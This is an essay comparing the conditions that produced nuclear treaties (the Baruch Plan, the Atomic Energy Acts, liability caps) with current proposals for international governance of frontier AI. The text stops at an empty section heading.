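# Why nuclear technology obtained treaties, and whether the same conditions hold for AI

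## Why AI is compared with nuclear technology

Between 1957 and the 1990s, governments brought nuclear weapons and nuclear power under a set of international agreements. They founded an agency to promote and inspect civilian nuclear work, banned most test explosions, agreed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states, and capped parts of the American and Soviet arsenals. No comparable agreements exist for artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023, company heads, politicians and scholars have proposed creating them, and many take the nuclear agreements as their model. Whether the model fits depends on what conditions made the nuclear agreements possible and how many of those conditions hold for AI in late 2026.

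### Who makes the comparison

The best-known version of the comparison comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), he and two colleagues wrote that the most powerful future systems would probably need "something like an IAEA". The IAEA, or International Atomic Energy Agency, was founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to inspect it. Altman made the same case again in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*.

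Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis, the company's co-founder, had proposed an American body that would screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. In Dublin that October, he said that experts in nuclear and biological safety could help to contain risky AI systems, as Cybernews reported in *Google's AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*.

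Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has drawn on at least three parts of nuclear history. In Bloomberg's *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), he identified with Leo Szilard rather than with Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the bomb. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, helped persuade Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build a bomb, and in 1945 he organised a petition against using the weapon on Japan without first offering it a chance to surrender. At Davos in January 2026, as Parekh recounted in *AI*, Amodei invoked the effort to keep nuclear technology out of hostile hands when he likened selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear technology to North Korea. In an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he offered the arms agreements with the Soviet Union as a possible model for a "speed limit"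 on AI, but said he did not know whether such a limit was possible, because the military advantage from pulling ahead is so large.

Some in Washington have also used the comparison to argue for racing to build AI. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs. The programme would aim to reach human-level AI before China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists a Manhattan Project for AI among the policy ideas adapted from nuclear history, alongside an IAEA for AI, which would restrain such a race. Comparing AI with nuclear technology therefore does not settle what governments should do about it.

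AI is also compared with the industrial revolution, during which nobody negotiated a treaty to contain the steam engine. In September 2026, Altman and Amodei both urged the UN Security Council to cooperate on AI. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Sound The Alarm On AI Risks At UN*.

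### Fission, reactors and bombs

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus can split in two, a process called fission. Each fission releases tens of millions of times as much energy as burning one atom of carbon, along with two or three neutrons that can split other nuclei. Whether this chain reaction grows depends on $k$, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. One fission leads, on average, to $k^n$ fissions in the $n$th round.

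Engineers hold a power reactor at $k = 1$, where each fission causes one more on average. The rate of fission stays level, and the heat makes steam that drives a turbine. Bomb designers want $k$ well above 1 in a compact lump of metal. With $k = 2$, about eighty doublings split a kilogram of uranium. Each doubling takes around a hundred-millionth of a second, so the explosion is over in less than a microsecond.

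Only the fissile materials, plutonium and highly enriched uranium, can sustain that reaction in a bomb, and both have to be manufactured. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most modern plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges, so that the heavier atoms drift outwards, and pass the slightly richer gas through long chains of machines. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while bomb makers prefer about 90 percent, but a plant that has reached 5 percent has already done well over half the work of reaching 90. Plutonium forms inside reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a chemical plant can then separate it from the spent fuel.

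Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes, and the same plants can serve both. But inspectors can look for a specific material that is rare, emits radiation, and can be produced only in large, expensive facilities.

### What it takes to train a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose results depend on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called model weights. The weights start random. During training, computers feed the network a passage of text, have it predict the next fragment of a word, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of fragments. In later stages, developers give the model tasks, such as programming problems, and reinforce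 whatever led to good answers.

The main ingredients are data and compute, the processing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic for the first stage at

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of text fragments. Take 500 billion weights and 20 trillion fragments. The total is about $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which would occupy a single chip doing $10^{15}$ operations a second for 1,900 years. Developers get it done in weeks by running tens of thousands of chips together.

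This is why some researchers regard advanced chips as the uranium of AI. The chips are physical objects that few firms can make. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 work on governing compute Hatz reviews, develop the parallel and note where it fails. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. The finished weights have no nuclear counterpart. In the example above, they would fill about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and whoever has them can copy and run the model without repeating the training. Plutonium can't be copied, and its owner would notice if ten kilograms were stolen.

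AI is also a general-purpose technology that people use across most of the economy, as they do electricity. Fission has two large uses and several small ones. A government that restricted enrichment in 1960 affected one industry, whereas limits on frontier training would eventually affect nearly every industry.

### From Hiroshima to the treaties

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and a second on Nagasaki three days later. The main international agreements on nuclear technology came over the next half century.

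| Year | Agreement | What it did | Years after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Statute of the IAEA | Set up an agency to promote and inspect peaceful nuclear work | 12 |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | 18 |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Committed states without nuclear weapons to remain without them | 23 |
| 1972 | First US–Soviet arms limits | Capped missile launchers and missile defences | 27 |
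| 1986 | Convention on Early Notification | Required states to report accidents that could affect their neighbours | 41 |
| 1997 | Model Additional Protocol | Widened the IAEA's rights of inspection | 52 |

Each year is when states signed or adopted the text, except for the IAEA, whose statute dates from 1956 and took effect in 1957. The 1972 entry covers two agreements signed on the same day. They began what the Arms Control Association's *Toward a New Nuclear Arms Control Framework Arrangement* (2022) describes as five decades of verifiable limits between the two powers. Both were arms control agreements, which limit weapons that the parties already have or could build. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was about non-proliferation, meaning preventing more states or groups from acquiring nuclear weapons.

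Governments discussed international control in 1946, during the long gap at the start of the table, but the talks failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 and Britain followed in 1952, so every agreement in the table came after the American monopoly had ended.

AI is at an early stage by comparison. Four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and there was no nuclear agreement four years after Hiroshima. This is some evidence against the view that diplomacy on AI has already failed, but it offers little reassurance. The starting date is arbitrary, since AI has had no event equivalent to Hiroshima, and the pace is different. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety, whereas the first four nuclear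 agreements came at least four years apart.

### What scholars have taken from the nuclear case

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, has made the fullest survey of this literature. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that combined AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control" or "IAEA", then checked the reference lists for more. Hatz excluded works that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued only for extending existing law to cover military AI. The 43 works included are all mainly about AI risk or governance, and all draw explicitly on the nuclear domain.

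The comparisons fall into four problem areas. The first is the early years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at control. Katja Grace studied Szilard's campaign to keep fission research secret and judged its success limited or ambiguous at best, a finding that is relevant when an AI executive names Szilard as a model. Toby Ord concluded from the presence of Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project that developers cannot count on secrecy to give them time for safety work at the last minute, because rivals will be close behind.

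The second area is security and strategy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return, to AI. In their version, "mutual assured AI malfunction", rivals deter each other by being able to sabotage each other's AI projects. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues modelled AI competition as part arms race and part patent race, and found that spending on safety can raise the total risk if it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

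The third area is international institutions and agreements. Its main topic is verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Most of these scholars doubt that anyone could copy the IAEA for software. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful, provided that inspectors focus on chips and governments develop the methods early. The fourth area is domestic safety regulation, where scholars look at nuclear power stations and their regulators. One proposal would require AI developers to show in advance that their risks fall below a fixed threshold, as nuclear operators must. Hatz describes this group of works as quite optimistic.

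Critics often object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for the comparison to help. Hatz replies that these critics consider only whether nuclear policies can be copied, and that the comparison has at least three other uses, none of which requires as close a resemblance as copying a policy would. It provides concepts, such as deterrence and strategic stability, that help people say exactly how the two situations differ. It offers warnings from policies that failed. It also makes bolder options respectable. Serious people once proposed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body, so a similar proposal for AI is at least open to discussion.

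That seems right for concepts and bold options, but less convincing for warnings. If a nuclear plan failed because one side suspected the other of locking in its lead, the failure is a warning for AI only where the same suspicion exists. A warning therefore needs as much resemblance as a template does, in the respect that caused the failure. The selection rules also bias the sample, because scholars who think the comparison is pointless seldom work through a nuclear case and then make recommendations from it. The 43 works are therefore good evidence of how people use the analogy, but weak evidence that it is sound.

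### The limits of a single case

A deeper difficulty is that nuclear technology has only one history. Hatz cites Ord's point that history offers no counterfactuals. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without the bombing of Hiroshima, or with private companies in charge of the uranium. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe add that the surviving record may be biased. Several possible causes of each treaty had occurred together by the time it was signed, so a reader who favours one explanation will usually find evidence for it.

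Several people who shaped early nuclear policy thought the bomb's spread was unstoppable. For Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA and author of *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, it is therefore too simple to say that the shock of 1945 convinced world leaders they had to prevent it. Röhrlich also disputes the common claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most proliferation crises have been arguments over where that line ran, and governments drew it by negotiation. They adopted the instruments that states would accept, which were seldom the most foolproof. Röhrlich adds that whoever proposes rules for a technology is usually also claiming leadership in it, which applies to AI executives as much as to presidents.

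In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026), who both study nuclear policy, doubt that AI governance should start with treaties. They argue that for both AI and nuclear weapons, governing the technology domestically is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks.

Nuclear technology is a single case, but governments tried many times to reach agreements on different parts of it, and some attempts failed. Comparing these attempts can at least rule out some explanations. For example, the horror of Hiroshima was not enough to produce a treaty, since an attempt in 1946 failed. The attempts are not independent, because the same two superpowers dominated nearly all of them and each treaty built on earlier ones, so comparing them can weaken an explanation more easily than prove one. The sensible approach is to ask what made each agreement possible, and then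 whether that condition holds for AI. The 1946 attempt, which was the most ambitious, comes first.

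## How the Baruch Plan failed in 1946

In June 1946, ten months after the atomic bombings of Japan, the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority and eventually to give up its bombs. The offer became known as the Baruch Plan, after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the United Nations. It had failed by the end of the year, even though the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was recent, the United Nations was new, and only the United States had the weapon. Its failure is a strong counterexample to the idea that a visible catastrophe is enough to produce a treaty.

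### What the public learned, and when

President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima within a day and said the bomb had more power than 20,000 tons of TNT. Less than a week later, the government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb's physics and production. The public therefore knew almost at once how powerful the bomb was and roughly how it worked.

People took much longer to learn what the bomb had done to its victims. Estimates of the dead in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000, many of whom died of burns or radiation sickness in the weeks after the explosions. When the reporter Wilfred Burchett described the sickness in London's *Daily Express* that September, American officials disputed his account. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told senators in November that doctors said radiation was "a very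 pleasant way to die". In Japan the American occupation authorities censored reporting on the bombings, and the US military kept film of the victims from the public for more than twenty years. In an August 1945 Gallup poll, 85 percent of Americans approved of the attacks.

John Hersey's account of six Hiroshima survivors appeared on 31 August 1946, eleven weeks after Baruch had presented the American terms. *The New Yorker* gave it a whole issue, which sold out quickly, and the ABC network had actors read it on the radio. Yet neither the American nor the Soviet government changed its main demands in the remaining four months of negotiations. Stalin controlled the Soviet press and faced no public pressure that could have made him change them. Even in the West, public alarm had to be sustained. In June, ten months after the bombings, *The Spectator* (1946) wrote that someone would have to keep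 the question before the public mind.

Governments had a reason to sign a treaty because they had seen at Hiroshima how terrible the atomic bomb was, but they had also seen that it worked.

### The scientists' campaign

Some physicists argued for international control before anyone had used the bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr wanted the Americans to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on control, because he thought the alternative was an arms race. He did not work out how control would operate, and his memorandum to Roosevelt did not cover verification or what would happen to existing plants. In September, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing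 to the Russians.

That same month, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, advised the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb just under five years later.

The Franck Report followed in June 1945. James Franck chaired a committee of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory that included Leo Szilard. They argued that the United States could not keep its lead for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any later agreement. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to foreign representatives in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied within days that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

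After Hiroshima the scientists could campaign in public. They formed associations and founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Their slogan was "One World or None". The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* recounts that Freda Kirchwey had published an editorial with that title days after the bombing. Kirchwey thought that without an international body in charge of the bomb, humanity's end was a matter of time. A 1946 book of essays with the same title, by Einstein, Oppenheimer and others, became a bestseller.

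Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why such radical ideas reached governments. People expected any future major war to wipe out cities. They had just lived through a war that seemed to prove ordinary politics inadequate, and the United States was already building new international institutions. The scientists had also become famous. Self-interest helped too. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with, and he turned to cooperation when it did not. In December 1945 he took a plan for control in stages to Moscow, and Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission to study the problem.

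Yet by October 1945 *The Nation* had already lost confidence in world government, judging it unfeasible for the moment because fear of a possible foe was politically stronger than the more distant fear of atomic destruction. That forecast proved fairly accurate over the next fourteen months.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

Byrnes needed an American position for the new commission, so he appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee appointed a five-member panel of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a government electricity company. Oppenheimer was the only physicist; the other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical engineering companies. After seven weeks the panel produced the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which remains the most detailed plan for international control from this period.

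In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the idea of outlawing the bomb and relying on inspectors to enforce the ban. Peaceful and military work share most of the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a country meant to do with a lawful plant. They would need to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon and know as much as the operators did. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single plant of the kind that enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Besides checking meters, those inspectors would have to keep track of where scientists, and probably even students, were working.

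The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that the human difficulties of inspection were worse than the technical ones. Good scientists would not want a career of policing and auditing. Foreign inspectors with special privileges would cause friction wherever they went, in America as much as anywhere. And every country would still be building up its own atomic industry and suspecting its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

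The consultants' alternative depended on uranium being the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, which meant that whoever controlled uranium controlled nuclear technology. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, a United Nations agency that would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into bomb material. The Authority would also run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do all other nuclear work under licence, including using radioactive materials in medicine and science, and running small research reactors and some power stations.

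If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any national mine would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The consultants called this a "red light". Inspectors would look for prohibited activities, which is much easier than working out the purpose of permitted ones. The Authority would also do real research, which would attract able scientists and keep it informed about new ways to cheat.

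The plan's weakest technical point was its line between safe and dangerous work, which relied on "denaturing", or mixing bomb material with something that would leave it usable as reactor fuel but not as an explosive. Zaidi and Dafoe write that this is not possible, which is right for plutonium. Engineers can dilute uranium-235 with uranium-238, but an enrichment plant can reverse this. The consultants knew that a country could remove the additive with effort, and they estimated that anyone who diverted fuel from a licensed power station would need two or three years to make a few bombs from it.

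The plan also allowed for failure, offering countries warning more than prevention. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others would have facilities of their own and time to respond.

Even the generous American plan would have kept the American lead for years. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when talks began, or even when the Authority opened. The United States would have to stop eventually, but the date would be decided later. It would also disclose its secrets in stages, and the committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable rival up to one year of a five-year effort. The consultants added that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed partway through, because the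 existing plants were on its soil.

### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

Baruch, Truman's choice to represent the United States on the UN commission, did not want to just deliver someone else's report. He kept the Authority but gave it a smaller role, leaving uranium mining and refining to private industry, as Zaidi and Dafoe note. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants had relied on openness and cooperative security rather than immediate punishment, but Baruch made punishment central to the plan. In his speech of 14 June, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said that no country should be able to veto it.

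Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto enforcement. Baruch argued against allowing this because there would be no time for debate. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants, he said, might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The Soviet Union saw the veto as its main protection in the early United Nations, where it could expect to lose most votes. Time magazine reported that the speech was warmly approved in the hall but that delegates complained privately that the veto clause was "unrealistic".

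Baruch also fixed the order of events. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over the remaining know-how only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Zaidi and Dafoe single out his insistence on an early survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would reveal secrets at the start, while the United States gave up little and could withdraw later without losing much. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Barnard and colleagues had already said that control of raw materials, with access for surveyors, must come first.

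Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a counterproposal that reversed the sequence. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would also have six months to pass its own laws against violations, according to a newspaper report from that week (National Library of New Zealand, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*). A committee under the Security Council would oversee compliance, and the veto would remain.

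| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | International authority | International authority | Each country |
| When the US gives up its bombs | At a stage to be negotiated | After controls and penalties work | Within three months |
| Who punishes violators | Not settled | The treaty's members, with no veto | Each country, under its own laws |

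The United States could not accept the Soviet proposal for a ban because it would have had to disarm before anyone had inspected the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe report that, in historians' view, the Soviet Union did not expect the United States to accept, and made the offer for propaganda and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. They also think Baruch was wrong to fight for the clause removing the Security Council veto on sanctions. If a great power built a bomb in defiance of the treaty, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, which other countries could make without a Security Council vote. The clause therefore gained the United States almost nothing, and it gave the Soviet Union a public reason to refuse the plan.

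The United States and the Soviet Union continued their nuclear programs during the negotiations. The US Navy held two atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, the first seventeen days after Baruch's speech. On 25 December, Soviet physicists started their first reactor, in Moscow. On 30 December, according to an Eisenhower Library chronology hosted by ICAAD, the commission approved the principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. No system of control could work without Soviet consent, so the Soviet abstention amounted to a veto. According to the US Energy Department's history on OSTI, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947, though token debate continued into 1948.

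### Why the talks failed

Many writers on AI blame the American terms for the plan's failure. According to Hatz, *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. The terms support that reading, because an American negotiator trying to keep the lead for as long as possible would have written something close to Baruch's speech.

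But Stalin had decided to build a bomb long before he saw the plan's terms. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme. David Holloway, the leading historian of that programme, concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Roosevelt had taken Bohr's advice and told him about the American one. Hiroshima frightened American scientists into proposing world control, but it persuaded Stalin to build faster, because he saw that his wartime ally had a decisive weapon and he did not.

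Papers from Stalin's archive in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, most of them from the last three months of 1946, show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. In November Molotov suggested adding to the Soviet proposal an international control body created through the Security Council. This was a concession of sorts, but it would have left the veto in place. Soviet interest in the talks is therefore weak evidence that the Soviet Union was willing to give up its bomb project.

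Secrecy also damaged trust and hampered the talks. The Americans and British had hidden the bomb project from the Soviet Union, their ally, but Soviet spies found it anyway, so the secrecy gained little time. The consultants had to leave facts out of their report for security reasons, and they warned that the UN commission could not begin its work unless the United States released some of the information it was withholding. Instead, Congress passed a law in August 1946 that restricted the sharing of atomic information. Zaidi and Dafoe argue more generally that secrecy harms deliberation inside governments as well as trust between them. Still, more openness would have left many other sources of suspicion in place.

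The Cold War also contributed to the plan's failure. In February and March 1946, before Baruch had written his plan, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, the Soviet Union missed a deadline for withdrawing its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by the middle of the year, the American administration had given up hope of agreement and both sides were negotiating for propaganda.

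Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. If that is right, nobody can say which one was decisive, and fairer American terms would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin's decision seems the most important, because it came first and did not depend on anything Baruch wrote. But Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written far more about American policy than Soviet policy, which may make American mistakes look larger than they were. The United States also never made a fairer offer, so we don't know how Stalin would have responded to one.

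The plan also had a problem of order that better drafting could not easily have solved, because only the United States had bombs. If the United States disarmed first, it would lose its advantage over a country that might be building bombs in secret. If inspection came first, the Soviet Union would reveal its mines and factories to a rival that could still bomb them. Overlapping the stages, as Byrnes's version had allowed, would have reduced the risk to each side without removing it. The later American–Soviet limits came only after both countries had large arsenals.

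The visible horror of the 1945 atomic bombings led the United States to make international control of the plants that produce bomb material its official policy, an idea that would have seemed extreme in ordinary times. But the horror did not create enough trust for either the American or the Soviet government to act first.

### AI plans that keep the leader ahead

Several proposals for AI resemble Baruch's in that the leading country sets the terms and keeps its lead while they take effect. Belfield (2025) sets out one of the most developed of these in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would monitor national rules on frontier AI, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" would build on existing export controls to stop advanced chips from spreading. The United States would also lead a partnership of allied governments and companies to develop AI.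 Hassabis's proposal for an American-led watchdog is similar.

Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz summarises them, warn that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. The history of 1946 only partly supports that warning. Unfair terms gave Stalin an easy reason to refuse, but he would probably have refused fair ones too. Equal treatment looks necessary for an AI agreement with China, but far from sufficient.

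Baruch's plan also needed a Soviet signature to work. Export controls on chips work without China's agreement for as long as the United States and its allies dominate the supply, so Belfield's scheme could start with only those countries as members. It would then be a way of staying ahead of China rather than an agreement with it, and China would have the same incentive Stalin had to build its own supply as quickly as possible.

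The United States and China mistrust each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946. A July 2026 article from NIPP, a Washington think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, argues that China wants arms control for AI because it is behind and intends to cheat. American officials could have said much the same of Gromyko's proposed ban. It is reasonable to suspect a country that is behind and asks the leader to stop, or a leader that offers to stop later. The gap in AI is narrower than the nuclear gap in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. That may make it a little easier to agree on who moves first.

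Other accounts fault the plan's scale more than its fairness. The campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, even when doing so would benefit everyone. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post on superintelligence, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The later nuclear agreements were all partial, which supports this view. However, this does not show that partial measures would be enough for AI, and the nuclear ones did not stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands of warheads.

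Defenders of ambitious plans reply that governments did at least take the 1946 proposals seriously. Hatz notes that Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) have revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control for emerging technologies, though they accept that it would greatly limit national sovereignty. Zaidi and Dafoe think governments take such proposals seriously when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is already in crisis. In 1946 the crisis was the world war that had just ended, which had led people to found new institutions. AI may well be disruptive enough, but governments are not building comparable institutions today that a plan for AI could be part of.

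Lilienthal's consultants believed in their plan, and all signs suggest that much of the public did too, but the administration that put it to the United Nations had within weeks stopped expecting agreement. A government risks little by endorsing a bold plan if it is confident that its rival will refuse. Official support for an international AI authority would therefore be weak evidence of commitment by itself. Better evidence would be a leading country giving up something valuable before it knew whether the others would follow.

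## Government ownership under the US Atomic Energy Acts

The United States could offer its bombs and plants to an international authority in 1946 because it owned all of them. The Army had run the Manhattan Project, and companies such as DuPont had built and operated the plants under contract. On 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch's speech, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which kept nuclear technology under government control. Private companies own today's frontier AI models, so a government that wanted to limit them by treaty would first have to bind those companies under domestic law.

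### The state monopoly of 1946

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissile material in the United States, including any produced later. The Commission could lend material to researchers and hospitals, but never enough for a bomb. It also owned every plant able to produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time, though contractors could run these plants if they accepted frequent inspection. Controls were looser at earlier stages of production. People could still mine uranium on private land, but they needed a licence to sell or move it once it was mined.

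Congress also made nuclear knowledge secret by default. A new category, "restricted data", covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power, unless the Commission decided that publication would do no harm. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret without any official having to classify it. Even a bomb design that a physicist worked out alone at home would be a state secret. Anyone who passed on restricted data in order to injure the United States could be executed if the jury recommended it. The secrecy rule has been hard to enforce against the press. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case when a newspaper published similar information.

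Civilians ran the Commission. The president appointed its members with the Senate's consent, and the armed forces had a liaison committee that could appeal to the president if it disagreed with the Commission. The Commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. The military gained custody of nearly all the weapons from Eisenhower's presidency onwards, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, but still needed presidential authority to use them.

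A clause important for diplomacy provided that if the United States later joined a treaty on atomic energy, any conflicting part of the Act would lapse. Congress could promise this easily because a treaty would have taken property from almost nobody except a federal agency.

The other early nuclear powers had state programmes too. In the Soviet Union, a ministry with the cover name "Medium Machine Building" ran the bomb programme from 1953. A government department built Britain's first bomb, and a public body, the Atomic Energy Authority, took over in 1954. When the American, Soviet and British governments negotiated a test ban in 1963, each owned its bombs and test sites, and none had to ask a company to stop testing. State ownership was not sufficient for agreement, since the American and Soviet governments also owned their programmes in 1946, when they failed to agree.

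### Private reactors and the limit on liability

By 1954 the Eisenhower administration wanted companies to build nuclear power stations and wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries under its Atoms for Peace programme. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private firms own reactors for the first time, but the government still owned the fuel.

Anyone who wanted to own or run a reactor needed a licence. To get one for commercial use, a company had to meet the Commission's safety standards, hand over whatever technical information the Commission judged necessary for security and safety, and be free of foreign control. Licences lasted at most forty years. The people at the controls needed their own licences. If Congress declared a war or national emergency, the Commission could enter a plant, take back the fuel or run the reactor itself.

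Even with licences available, the industry refused to build reactors without a limit on what it might owe after an accident. In 1957 the Commission estimated that a large accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage, according to Multinational Monitor (1986). Private insurers would cover only $60 million. Congress responded that September by passing the Price–Anderson Act. The US Senate's *Senate Report 109-99* gives the original cap as $560 million per accident, or 8 percent of the Commission's estimate for property damage. The private insurance made up $60 million of this, and the government provided the other $500 million. The Department of Energy (2021) says the Act was meant to guarantee money for victims and to help a private industry grow.

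The system has since shifted most of the cost to the operators. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 large American reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor. Together these sources cover roughly $16.3 billion, and Congress would have to decide who paid for anything above that. No American accident has exceeded the private insurance, but damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has passed $90 billion. Critics therefore call the cap on liability a subsidy. Supporters reply that the system pays victims faster and more reliably than ordinary lawsuits would.

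The government had given up ownership of the reactors but kept most of its control. In 1960, an American power company still depended on it for fuel, a licence, much of its technical knowledge and most of its accident cover.

### Frontier AI in private hands

AI companies depend on the government for much less. They own their model weights, hire their own researchers and raise money from investors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic, in its leaked share prospectus, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

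These companies make money by spreading their product. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives this as a reason it is so hard to prevent the spread of AI models. Most customers use a frontier model through its developer's computers, so the developer can withdraw access. But Meta and several Chinese companies have published the weights of some of their models. Anyone can keep a copy of these weights, so nobody can recall them the way the Commission could recall uranium from a university laboratory.

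Another difference is that in 1946 the government held the secrets and decided what companies could learn, whereas AI companies now decide how much to show the government. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI, and his administration then drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish it. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected that a process giving the government priority access should not be confidential.

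### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

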